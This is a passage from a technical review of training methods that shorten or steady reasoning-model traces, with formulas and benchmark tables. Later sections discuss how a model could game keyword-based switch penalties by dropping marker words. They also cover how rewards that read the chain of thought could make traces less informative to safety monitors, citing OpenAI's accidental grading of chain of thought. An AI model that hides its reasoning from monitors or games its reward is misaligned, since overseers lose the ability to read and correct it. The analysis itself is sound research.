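
$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid Q, T_i) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid Q, T_i) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

- *Q* is the problem and *T* with a subscript is the thought the model had abandoned.
- *y* with the subscript *w* is the preferred continuation, and with the subscript *l* the rejected one. The bars give their lengths in tokens.
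- log π is the log-probability the model gives a continuation, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Dividing by the length turns the sum into an average per token.
- β, set to 2 or 3, controls how strongly a difference between the two averages counts.
- γ is a margin. The preferred continuation has to lead by more than this before the loss becomes small. For the 1.5B model it was 1.
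- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the preferred continuation and −0.6 for the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression in brackets is σ(−0.8), or 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −0.9, the expression becomes σ(0.2), or 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60.

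SteadyThought divides by length because the preferred continuation is usually much shorter than the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an older and widely used method, adds up contributions from all tokens, so a long rejected continuation can dominate the comparison. SteadyThought takes its averaging from SimPO, and its own contribution is to apply it at the point where the model left the thought.

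### What SteadyThought achieved

Peng and colleagues tested four models on MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and LiveCode. The averages in the table cover all four sets.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% → 57.3% | −30.0% | 27.5% → 30.8% | −32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% → 84.2% | −34.5% | 62.1% → 64.6% | −29.9% |
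| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7% → 82.0% | −19.3% | 60.4% → 64.6% | −16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% → 87.8% | −20.4% | 67.1% → 73.8% | −18.5% |

Accuracy rose by 1.85 to 4.0 points on average, while the traces became 19% to 35% shorter. None of TIP, NOWAIT and SEAL matched both improvements. SEAL gave Qwen3-32B nearly the same accuracy (87.6%) but saved half as many tokens. The comparison did not include SmartSwitch.

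Qwen3-8B had the largest accuracy gain, mostly from programming, where its score rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. It gained about 1.5 points on the three mathematics sets. TIP, NOWAIT and SEAL all raised its programming score by a similar amount, so the programming gain probably has little to do with recognising promising thoughts.

The limit of 14,336 tokens per response may also account for some of the improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low limits reduce accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions, because they cut responses off before the answer. A model that writes less will therefore finish more often. Under this limit, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 60.4% on AIME 2024 before SteadyThought training and 64.6% after it. Zhang and colleagues report a higher score, 69.7%, for the original model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and no one has reported how the trained model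 does with that limit.

Peng and colleagues illustrate their method with an example that shows this effect. Qwen3-8B had to find *p*, *q* and *r* such that x³ − 3x² + 4x − 1 is a factor of x⁹ + *p*x⁶ + *q*x³ + *r*. Before training, the model found the correct values, 6, 31 and −1, but kept checking them by other methods, ran into an apparent contradiction, and hit the token limit in its eleventh thought. After training, it answered correctly in four thoughts and 7,413 tokens. By the definitions used here, the original failure is overthinking, since the model already had the answer.

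### Leaving a bad thought

A model that learns to persist might also persist with bad ideas. To test this, Peng and colleagues collected responses to problems from MATH500, AIME 2024 and other sets, choosing ones whose first thought DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged to be wrong. They then had the original model and the trained model each continue from that thought.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens in the continuation |
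|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13.2% → 20.3% | 7,838 → 5,468 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% → 26.6% | 9,830 → 6,783 |

The trained models recovered slightly more often and with fewer tokens. This is encouraging for SteadyThought, because Fan and colleagues had found that their version of the TIP penalty made recovery less likely. Some of the gain could again come from finishing within the limit. The 3-point difference for Qwen3-8B may also be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how many problems were in the test. Still, these results don't suggest that the training made the models more likely to persist with wrong thoughts.

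Peng and colleagues also tested the two models on Chinese school-leaving exam questions, after training them only on English mathematics. The 1.5B model's score rose from 80.2% to 83.7% with 38% fewer tokens, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 86.0% to 88.4% with 58% fewer. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models learned more than just to avoid certain English words. That seems right if the models reasoned in Chinese, which the paper does not state. But the models may simply have learned to write less, which would also carry over to Chinese.

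Responses also got shorter on long puzzle stories, commonsense questions and medical questions. On the puzzle stories, the 1.5B model's responses shrank from 2,590 tokens to 592, and its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 46.3%.

### Persistence or brevity

On their main test sets, Peng and colleagues report the largest saving, 63.8%, for Qwen3-8B on the primary-school problems of GSM8K. The model's accuracy there was 95.6% before training and 95.7% after. Because the model already solved almost every problem, there were few promising thoughts to lose, so the training must mostly have removed overthinking. The same model's saving on AIME 2024 was 30%.

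The training pairs favour brevity. Averaging per token keeps length out of the loss calculation, but the preferred text still shows a model stopping soon, while the rejected text shows one going on. The preferred text also contains little explicit checking, because the blocked words include "check" and "verify". The method doesn't require the original response to have been wrong, either. If a model solves a problem in its third thought and then confirms the answer five times, the third thought passes the test, and training on the pair teaches the model to skip the confirmation.

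The clearest cases of underthinking may be missing from the training data. Peng and colleagues trained with a window of 6,144 tokens and dropped longer examples. In the ellipse response, the model wrote 7,270 tokens after abandoning its first thought, so a pair built from that thought would not fit.

The missing context creates another shortcut. The original model wrote the rejected text with all its earlier thoughts in context, but in training the model is given only the problem and one thought. In the polynomial example, a later thought returns to "the first approach", which refers to nothing once the earlier thoughts are removed. The model can reduce the loss by making such references less likely, without learning which thoughts are promising. When it later solves a real problem, its earlier thoughts are back in context, so what it learned from isolated thoughts may not apply.

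A comparison of training methods gives some evidence that SteadyThought does more than shorten the model's output. The table shows each method's accuracy and token count on AIME 2024.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5%, 11,273 | 62.1%, 10,895 |
| Imitating the preferred continuation | 20.8%, 6,650 | 60.8%, 8,663 |
| DPO from a single thought | 26.7%, 11,364 | 60.0%, 10,628 |
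| SimPO on whole traces | 29.2%, 10,592 | 60.8%, 9,151 |
| SteadyThought | 30.8%, 7,577 | 64.6%, 7,640 |

When the 1.5B model only imitated the preferred continuations, its responses became shorter than with SteadyThought, but its accuracy fell by almost 7 points. Learning from short, correct examples was therefore not enough, and the contrast with the rejected text must have contributed something. The other differences are smaller, and with eight attempts per problem, most of the gaps for Qwen3-8B could be chance. The comparison also lacks a model trained to prefer the shortest correct response to a longer one, which would show how much a preference for brevity can achieve by itself.

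Qwen3-8B's token savings depend heavily on the details of the method. Besides their main version, Peng and colleagues trained four others, two with different entropy thresholds and two that detected switches by markers alone or by entropy alone. On MATH500, these four needed between 3,458 and 3,642 tokens, about a quarter less than the original model. The main version needed 2,139, a saving of 55%. Its threshold was chosen by checking how well it divided the traces, so there is no sign of tuning on the test set. But since the other four versions all saved about a quarter, that is probably a better estimate of what the method would save if someone trained it again.

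### Retro-Search and the shortest trace

Retro-Search, which Lu and colleagues published in April 2025, is an older relative of SteadyThought and includes a test of brevity. It revises a finished trace by going back to each switch and exploring the path the model did not take. At the end of a thought, the software blocks words such as "wait" and "alternatively" for one step only, then lets the model continue freely to an answer. It does this twice at each switch and assigns every continuation a value:

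$$V(s_i) = \gamma^{N-i} R$$

*R* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, *N* − *i* is the number of steps left before the answer, and γ is 0.9. This γ is unrelated to the margin in SteadyThought's loss. If the original trace needed 30 more steps to reach the right answer, its value at that point is about 0.04. A new continuation that reaches the right answer in 12 steps has a value of about 0.28, so it replaces the rest of the trace. The search then moves on to the next thought in the revised trace.

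Unlike SteadyThought, Retro-Search lets the model see all earlier thoughts and check its work after the first step. However, it revises only traces that already end in the right answer. For these traces, the value of a continuation depends only on its number of steps, so the search replaces it only with a shorter one. The data therefore excludes wrong responses in which the model dropped a good idea, which are the kind that the underthinking score measures.

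Lu and colleagues trained models to imitate the revised traces. In their headline result, averaged over seven mathematics sets, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained on its own revised traces became 7.7% more accurate, with responses 31.2% shorter. That gain is relative. Accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.5% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, averaged over five runs, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.6% while responses became 21% shorter.

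Part of the 5-point gain in greedy score came from imitation alone. Training the same model on its own correct traces, without revising them, raised the score to 67.7%, so the revision added less than 2 points.

The test of brevity used a conventional model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on three versions of the 7B reasoning model's traces. The versions were the unrevised traces, the shortest of eight responses to each problem, and the traces from Retro-Search. The results below are for ordinary sampling.

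| Training traces | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 55.4% | 8,959 |
| Shortest of eight | 54.6% | 8,009 |
| Revised by Retro-Search | 55.8% | 8,263 |

Choosing the shortest traces saved slightly more tokens but reduced accuracy somewhat, while revising the traces did not reduce it. With greedy decoding, the accuracy ranking was the same except that the unrevised traces came last. This suggests that where a trace is shortened matters as well as by how much, though the 1.3-point difference is close to the margin of error of about one point on each score.

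The gains for larger models come mainly from easy problems. Lu and colleagues also had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B revise traces written by the full R1, then trained it on 12,000 of them. It averaged 81.0% across seven test sets, compared with 79.8% after training on the unrevised traces. On GSM8K it scored 94.6% against 83.0%, mostly because training on the unrevised traces had lowered its score from 92.5%. On the other six sets, the model trained on revised traces did slightly worse on average, 78.8% against 79.3%, and it scored lower on both AIME sets, where underthinking should matter most.

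## Penalising switches in the training reward

SteadyThought and Retro-Search train a model on continuations that researchers have selected in advance. Researchers can instead let the model write its own responses during reinforcement learning and penalise switching in the reward. Group Relative Segment Penalization (GRSP), a method from October 2025, does this by lowering the reward of responses that are split into many segments. It was designed to save tokens rather than to stop premature switches, so its results are only indirect evidence about underthinking.

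### Why an outcome reward leaves switching free

Because GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same credit, training discourages needless switches only if they lower the chance of success. Suppose half of a model's responses abandon a workable first approach and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half succeed 60% of the time. Correct responses then get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The responses that switch get −0.2 on average, so training somewhat discourages switching, although 40% of these responses still get +1. If both halves succeeded equally often, training would not discourage switching.

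Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, make a stronger claim about rewards that ignore length. In their mathematical model, a problem takes *K* successful steps to solve, and at each step the reasoning model does one of three things:

- It advances, which succeeds with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts.
- It idles, writing text that neither helps nor harms, such as a repeated check.
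- It stops and gives its answer.

Training maximises

$$J_\lambda = P(n_A \ge K) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

where *n* with the subscript *A* is the number of successful advances, *T* is the number of steps and λ is a charge per step. An outcome reward has λ = 0. The theorem states that in this case no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal, so the best strategy would be to reason for an unlimited time on average.

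As stated, the theorem is false. A model that advances until it has *K* successes and then stops always gets the answer right, and it needs *K*/*p* attempts on average, or six when *K* = 3 and *p* = 0.5. The proof assumes that the decision to stop doesn't depend on which attempts succeeded, but the model in the paper can act on everything that has happened so far. The better strategy that the proof constructs uses this history too, and its expected length is also finite.

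The theorem's conclusion does hold for a model that can't tell whether its attempts have succeeded, since one more attempt always raises its chance of success a little. Real models are somewhere between this case and a model that can always tell, because they judge their own progress imperfectly.

A weaker result still holds in every case. An outcome reward neither penalises nor favours idle steps. A model that makes its six attempts and adds 1,000 idle steps gets the same reward as one that adds none, whereas a penalty of 0.0001 per step would lower its reward by 0.1 for those idle steps.

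This doesn't apply directly to switches, because the mathematical model has a single count of progress and no separate approaches. A needless switch from which the language model recovers resembles a run of idle steps, but a switch that throws away progress would reduce the count, which the mathematical model doesn't allow. A long trace can also lose reward in practice, since a response that reaches the token limit before answering usually gets none.

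Zhai and colleagues propose their theorem as an explanation for redundancy they measured in 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models. They cut each trace after every step and forced the model to answer. Depending on the model and test set, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps came after the forced answer was first correct. But their earliest cut came after the first step, so they did not separate out problems the model could have answered with no reasoning. The measurements also cover only correct traces and don't distinguish switches from re-checks, so they are evidence of overthinking.

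### A weaker penalty for long wrong answers

The way GRPO averages over tokens also affects what a model learns from its failures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. Leaving out the limits on how far one update can go, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \log \pi(o_{i,t})$$

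where *o* is a response, *L* is its length in tokens, *G* is the number of responses in the group and *A* is the advantage. In the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. In a wrong response of 2,000 tokens, each token gets a push of about −0.00029. In one of 10,000 tokens, each gets only a fifth of that. Wrong responses with many switches tend to be long, so the penalty on each of their switch markers is especially weak.

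For correct responses, the division has the opposite effect and favours short ones. Length therefore has some effect on GRPO training even when the reward depends only on the outcome.

Liu and colleagues also criticise GRPO for dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. Without this division, the earlier advantages of +3.87 (for 1 correct response in 16) and +1.73 (for 4 in 16) would be much closer, at +0.94 and +0.75. This could matter for switching, because a rare success on a hard problem is likely to contain many switches, and the division strongly reinforces all of them.

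Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses substantially shorter on five test sets, with similar accuracy. They did not count switches, so the shorter wrong responses may contain fewer abandoned approaches or just less repetition.

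They also found the problem outside GRPO. All five open-source training programs they examined divided by response length even when running PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't include that division.

These habits can also arise before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote "wait" and reconsidered its work. An outcome reward may therefore preserve or amplify a tendency the model learned from ordinary text.

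### A charge for changing course

Reinforcement learning researchers had met a similar problem in video games. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play by choosing among "options", which are courses of action that each have a rule for picking moves and a rule for when to end. Without an incentive to persist, the programs learned to end every option after a single step.

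Their remedy was a deliberation cost, a charge η for each switch. For an option *o* in a situation *s*, let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the expected future reward from staying with it and *V*(*s*) the expected reward from choosing afresh. The difference is the advantage of staying:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

Training makes the program more likely to end the current option when *A* + η is negative and less likely when it is positive. The program therefore learns to drop an option only when keeping it is worse than choosing again by more than η. If η is 0.02 and choosing again is worth 0.50, the program keeps an option worth 0.49 but drops one worth 0.45.

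Such a margin can help because estimates of value are noisy. Suppose the current approach is better than the alternatives by 0.05, the program estimates this difference ten times, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a penalty, the program has a 2.5% chance of staying with the approach through all ten checks. A penalty of 0.1 raises that chance to 50%. If the approach is instead worse by 0.2, the program still leaves at 84% of checks, compared with 98% without the penalty. A moderate penalty therefore protects good approaches much more than it prolongs bad ones, provided that the estimates are accurate enough to tell them apart.

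The table shows final scores on four Atari games. In most rows, the program accounted only for the immediate penalty for a switch, but in the last row it also accounted for the penalties for later switches.

| Charge | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
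| 0.02, including later switches | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |

With a switching penalty of 0.02 that ignored later switches, the program scored higher in all four games than it did with no penalty. Raising the penalty to 0.03 lowered its scores in every game, and in Breakout it did worse than with no penalty. Taking later switches into account made the results erratic. In Amidar, a maze game, the penalised program kept to one option along corridors and switched mainly at intersections, where a change of direction makes sense.

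A thought in a reasoning trace resembles an option, but reasoning models lack the explicit choice of options that let Harb and colleagues count switches exactly. Their program also learned an estimate of each option's value. GRPO has no such estimate and learns only from the final score of each response. A penalty per switch in GRPO still makes switching less attractive overall, but nothing in the training compares the thought the model is leaving with its alternatives.

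### How GRSP scores a response

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply a penalty of this general kind to language models in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*. Their method, GRSP, splits each trace into segments, by default at keywords from a fixed list. In the traces they examined, QwQ-32B averaged 217 segments in 12,003 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 136 in 8,545, which is roughly 55 to 63 tokens per segment. QwQ-32B-Preview's thoughts about the ellipses averaged about 300 tokens, so most segment boundaries are probably not switches.

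GRSP sorts the segments into five groups by length. For each group *k*, it compares the number of segments in a response, *n*, with the numbers in the other responses to the same problem:

$$P^k = -\frac{n^k - \mathrm{mean}(n^k)}{\mathrm{std}(n^k)}$$

It then adds up the five results with weights *w* and adds a small multiple of the total to the accuracy reward *R*:

$$R' = R + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{5} w^k P^k$$

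The weights are 1.20 for the shortest segments, then 1.15, 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00 for the longest. The multiplier α is 0.005.

Suppose a model writes four responses with 10, 20, 30 and 40 segments, all in the longest group. The mean is 25 and the standard deviation is about 11.2. If the second and third responses are correct and the others wrong, the rewards are as follows.

| Segments | Answer | *P* | Reward | GRPO advantage |
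|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrong | +1.34 | 0.0067 | −0.987 |
| 20 | Right | +0.45 | 1.0022 | +1.004 |
| 30 | Right | −0.45 | 0.9978 | +0.996 |
| 40 | Wrong | −1.34 | −0.0067 | −1.013 |

The correct response with 20 segments gets less than 1% more credit than the one with 30, so the reward still depends mainly on correctness. If all the segments belonged to the shortest group, the effect would be 20% larger.

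Because the score is relative, the actual number of segments doesn't matter. Responses with 100, 101, 102 and 103 segments would get the same four values of *P*. If every response to a problem contains 100 needless segments, the penalty doesn't discourage them.

The weights also have less effect than they appear to, because they apply to standard deviations, not to individual segments, and long segments are rarer. Suppose one response in ten contains a single long segment and the others contain none. That segment penalises the response by 3 units of *P*. If the number of short segments has a standard deviation of 10, one extra short segment adds a penalty of only 0.12 units, even with the higher weight. GRSP can therefore penalise a rare long segment far more than a common short one, although the weights are meant to penalise long segments less.

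### Accuracy and length under GRSP

Song and colleagues chose these weights after comparing right and wrong responses from four reasoning models. Wrong responses had more segments in most length groups, and the gap was widest for short segments. This fits the earlier finding that wrong responses contain more switches, but problem difficulty could again explain part of the difference.

They started from Qwen-2.5-14B, a conventional model, and first trained it on long worked solutions. They then used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and the older Reinforce. Besides GRSP, they tested two length penalties, LCPO and O1-Pruner, which compare a response's length with a reference length. They evaluated the models on MATH500, on ten problems from the first AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize competition with eight attempts at each, and on 500 problems from Omni-MATH. The last two columns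 cover all 1,080 responses.

| Training | MATH500 | AIMO | Omni-MATH | Overall accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | 87.2% | 53.8% | 44.2% | 64.8% | 3,513 |
| Reinforce + LCPO | 86.4% | 57.5% | 42.4% | 63.9% | 5,009 |
| Reinforce + O1-Pruner | 85.2% | 60.0% | 40.4% | 62.6% | 3,477 |
| Reinforce + GRSP | 85.4% | 55.0% | 45.6% | 64.7% | 3,477 |
| GRPO | 85.2% | 60.0% | 45.4% | 64.9% | 3,643 |
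| GRPO + LCPO | 86.0% | 52.5% | 43.4% | 63.8% | 3,866 |
| GRPO + O1-Pruner | 85.0% | 61.3% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 3,579 |
| GRPO + GRSP | 86.2% | 60.0% | 43.8% | 64.6% | 3,427 |

GRSP had the highest overall accuracy of the penalised runs under both algorithms, about 2 points above O1-Pruner and 1 point above LCPO. Compared with training without a penalty, the GRSP model got one fewer answer right out of 1,080 with Reinforce and three fewer with GRPO. These differences are far too small to be meaningful, so GRSP seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all.

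The penalty also saved only 1% of tokens with Reinforce and 6% with GRPO. On MATH500, the Reinforce model's responses became 13% longer and its accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The savings came from Omni-MATH, where responses were 5% shorter with Reinforce and 8% shorter with GRPO. Small savings are expected from the worked example, in which the penalty barely changes the advantages.

GRSP reduced the average number of segments under Reinforce from 26.7 to 21.1, whereas both length penalties increased it (the next section discusses why). The experiment doesn't show whether GRSP reduced underthinking, because Song and colleagues did not check whether the model abandoned fewer promising thoughts. Their model also wrote far fewer segments than QwQ or R1, whose traces provided most of the evidence for underthinking. They tried starting from R1-style examples, but the responses were already too long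 before reinforcement learning to see how length changed during training.

### Reversing the weights

To test the weights, Song and colleagues reversed them, giving the longest segments a weight of 1.20 and the shortest 1.00. With Reinforce, accuracy and length at first rose faster than under the normal weights. The segments then became shorter and shorter, and accuracy collapsed. Under the normal weights, accuracy rose more steadily, and the segments eventually grew longer while whole responses became shorter. Song and colleagues conclude that penalising short segments most makes training more stable, because the model learns to think more thoroughly within each segment.

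The collapse is weak evidence for this. With α at 0.005, reversing the weights changes the reward by at most 0.001 for each standard deviation in a length group, and such a small change is unlikely to cause a collapse by itself. Reinforcement learning runs can also fail by chance, and the paper shows only one curve for each setting. When Song and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO, the reversed weights did not cause a collapse, though the normal weights again gave longer segments and shorter responses. The effect on these lengths is better supported than the claim about stability.

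### Changing the credit for particular words

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* keeps the reward unchanged but changes how much credit particular words get. Its training method, Dual Policy Preference Optimization (DuP-PO), uses the same eight words and phrases that Ding and colleagues suppressed during generation. Four, including "wait" and "hmm", usually mark re-checks. The other four, "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however", are classed as changes of thought.

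For each problem, the model writes four ordinary responses and four with the listed words blocked. DuP-PO then multiplies the GRPO advantage of certain tokens:

| Response | Tokens affected | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, right | All | 2 |
| Ordinary, wrong | Listed words | 2 |
| Ordinary, right, when a blocked response was also right | Listed words | 0 |
| Any other case | All other tokens | 1 |

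The multiplier of 0 addresses the credit problem. If the model can solve a problem without writing "alternatively", DuP-PO gives that word no credit in the ordinary responses that solved it. However, being able to solve the problem without such words doesn't show that a particular switch was needless. In a wrong response, DuP-PO doubles the penalty on every listed word, even one the model used to leave a dead end.

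Ding and colleagues also loosen a limit on updates. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen by 20%, so a "wait" that starts at 0.88 can fall only to about 0.70. DuP-PO keeps pushing until the probability reaches 0.1. But it applies no downward push to a listed word whose probability is already below 0.1, so it doesn't discourage a switch that the model samples despite its low probability.

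They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and tested it on six mathematics sets:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 6,105 |
| GRPO | 46.6% | 5,724 |
| DuP-PO | 47.9% | 5,162 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and DuP-PO added 1.3 points. On AIME 2025 it scored 21.7%, below GRPO's 23.2%. The test capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the untrained model averaged 7,410 tokens on AIME 2024, so some of the extra accuracy may again come from finishing within the limit. Since "wait" makes up 37% of the listed words in this model's responses, the method probably reduces re-checking more than switching.

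### Rewarding progress

A reward could also pay for what each attempt achieves. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats reasoning as a meta-reinforcement learning problem, in which a model is not expected to succeed immediately but to adapt over several episodes. If each attempt in a trace counts as an episode, a simple reward for progress would be

$$r_j = p_j - p_{j-1}$$

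where *p* is the chance that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop after attempt *j*. Suppose this chance starts at 0.1, stays there through three abandoned attempts and rises to 0.7 after the fourth. The first three attempts earn nothing and the fourth earns 0.6. Zhai and colleagues also recommend rewarding each verified advance, as one of three ways to remove the incentive problem, along with a length penalty and a token budget that depends on difficulty.

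Estimating these chances is expensive. With ten completions at each point, as An and colleagues used, a response with 25 thoughts would need 250.

Slow but promising approaches would also look worthless at first. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview's first thought about the ellipses would probably have received almost no reward. A reward for progress therefore identifies attempts that made no progress, but it doesn't show whether the model should have continued them. Testing that would require forcing the model to continue, as in SteadyThought.

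### Ways to satisfy the penalty without persisting

A reward for fewer segments could lead a model to give short, wrong answers, but this risk is limited at GRSP's setting. With the ten responses per problem that Song and colleagues used, the penalty can separate two responses by at most about 0.12. When correctness is worth 1, a wrong answer with few segments can therefore outscore other wrong answers but not a right one. If α were about eight times as large, it could in extreme cases outscore a right answer with many segments.

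A subtler difficulty arises when every response to a problem is wrong. The accuracy reward is then the same for all of them, so their rewards differ only in the segment penalty. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, it cancels α and magnifies these tiny differences. Four wrong responses with 10, 20, 30 and 40 segments would get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the model would learn to give up sooner on problems it can't solve. Song and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which should have prevented this because it normally discards problems whose responses are all right or all wrong. Anyone using GRSP without that filter would risk this effect.

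A model can also switch approaches without using the keywords that mark a switch. If two responses contain the same switches but one omits the keywords, GRSP's default version counts fewer segments in that response and gives it a higher reward. Training could therefore teach the model to omit the keywords and keep switching. A penalty applied during generation doesn't create this incentive, because it doesn't train the model.

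This possibility makes GRSP's results harder to interpret. Song and colleagues used keywords both to train the model and to count its segments afterwards. If the model had only dropped some keywords, the count would have fallen and the average segment would have appeared longer, because two segments with no keyword between them count as one. They interpret these same changes as deeper reasoning. The modest fall in total length suggests that the model did more than drop keywords, but an independent count of its thoughts would be a much better test.

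Another version of GRSP needs no keywords and instead places boundaries where the model's confidence in its next token dips. It did about as well, with 64.9% accuracy and 3,415 tokens under Reinforce. This version would be harder for a model to evade by avoiding particular words, though the model could still lower its count of boundaries by becoming more confident when it changes approach.

### Rewards that read the trace

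Unlike a pure outcome reward, GRSP and DuP-PO depend on the words of the trace. This matters for safety because the automated monitors described in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) read a model's reasoning to flag signs of harmful intent. The trace can reveal such intent even when training has taught the model not to show it in its answers. If the reward also depends on the trace, the model may learn to change how it words its reasoning without changing the reasoning itself.

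While training some recent models, OpenAI accidentally let language models that score transcripts see the chain of thought, and their scores affected the reward. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

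Penalising the number of segments is cruder than having another model grade the reasoning, and it doesn't reward the model for hiding any particular intention. But these penalties discourage some of the words that express doubt or a change of plan, and a monitor may rely on those words. A model that learned to switch without them would be harder to monitor, and its switches would be harder to count. Neither Song and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tested whether their training made the traces less informative.

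## How length penalties and switching penalties affect each other

A length penalty makes a response's reward depend on how many tokens it contains. Song and colleagues compared two length penalties with GRSP, and both increased the number of segments, even though a shorter trace has less room for abandoned approaches and might be expected to contain fewer switches.

### Four kinds of length penalty

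The simplest kind takes a fixed amount γ off the reward for every token in a correct answer. With *L* for the length of the response in tokens, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as

$$R' = \begin{cases}1 - \gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With γ = 0.00005, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens earns 0.7.

A second kind compares the response with a reference length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, give this formula for the exact version of LCPO:

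$$R' = R - \alpha\,|L - L_T|$$

Here *R* is the accuracy reward and *L_T* is a target length. The penalty is the same for an answer 1,000 tokens too short as for one 1,000 tokens too long. Song and colleagues instead describe the LCPO they tested as multiplying the accuracy reward by a factor that depends on the ratio of the response's length to a reference length. O1-Pruner uses a similar ratio but adds the result to the accuracy reward. This matters for wrong answers, because multiplying a reward of zero leaves it at zero, while an added term can favour a short wrong answer over a long one.

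Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a third kind, which compares responses to the same problem with one another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, give the formula as

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct response gets λ added to its accuracy reward, and a wrong one gets the lower of λ and zero. If the responses in a group range from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, a correct one of 6,000 tokens gets an extra 0.25. A wrong one of 6,000 gets nothing extra, and a wrong one of 12,000 loses 0.5.

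ThinkPrune cuts off responses at a length limit during training. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) explains that a response that reaches the limit usually contains no final answer, so it earns no reward. ThinkPrune then lowers the limit in stages.

### Equal length, different switching

Suppose a model solves a problem twice, using 6,000 tokens each time, once with 6 thoughts of 1,000 tokens and once with 60 thoughts of 100. Both traces earn 0.7 under the linear deduction above, get the extra 0.25 in the Kimi example, and keep their full reward under a cut-off of 8,000 tokens. LCPO and O1-Pruner also give them equal rewards, whatever the reference length, because none of these formulas includes the number of thoughts. A per-switch penalty, in contrast, doesn't depend on length, so it deducts the same amount from a trace with five switches whether the trace has 6,000 tokens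 or 18,000.

Trace length and thought-switching can still affect each other, because a trace's length is the number of thoughts multiplied by their average length. A model can shorten its trace by skipping unnecessary thoughts, wording its thoughts more briefly, or abandoning each thought sooner. The last of these could make underthinking worse.

Song and colleagues report a real pair much like the invented one. With the Reinforce algorithm, the models trained with O1-Pruner and with GRSP both averaged 3,477 tokens per response, but the O1-Pruner model's responses averaged about 52 segments and the GRSP model's about 21.

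### Segment counts under length penalties

The table gives the full measurements for the models trained with Reinforce. The last column is one average divided by another, so it is approximate.

| Training | Segments per response | Share in the shortest class | Tokens per response | Tokens per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 26.66 | Not reported | 3,513 | 132 |
| O1-Pruner | 51.97 | 79.17% | 3,477 | 67 |
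| LCPO | 142.12 | 91.36% | 5,009 | 35 |
| GRSP | 21.07 | 62.61% | 3,477 | 165 |

Multiplying the first two columns shows that the models differ mostly in how many very short segments they write. The O1-Pruner model wrote about 41 segments in the shortest class and 11 longer ones, the LCPO model about 130 and 12, and the GRSP model about 13 and 8.

Song and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of a reward based on token counts. They think this ambiguity interferes with learning from the accuracy reward, and the model resorts to a rapid series of short steps to maintain its performance.

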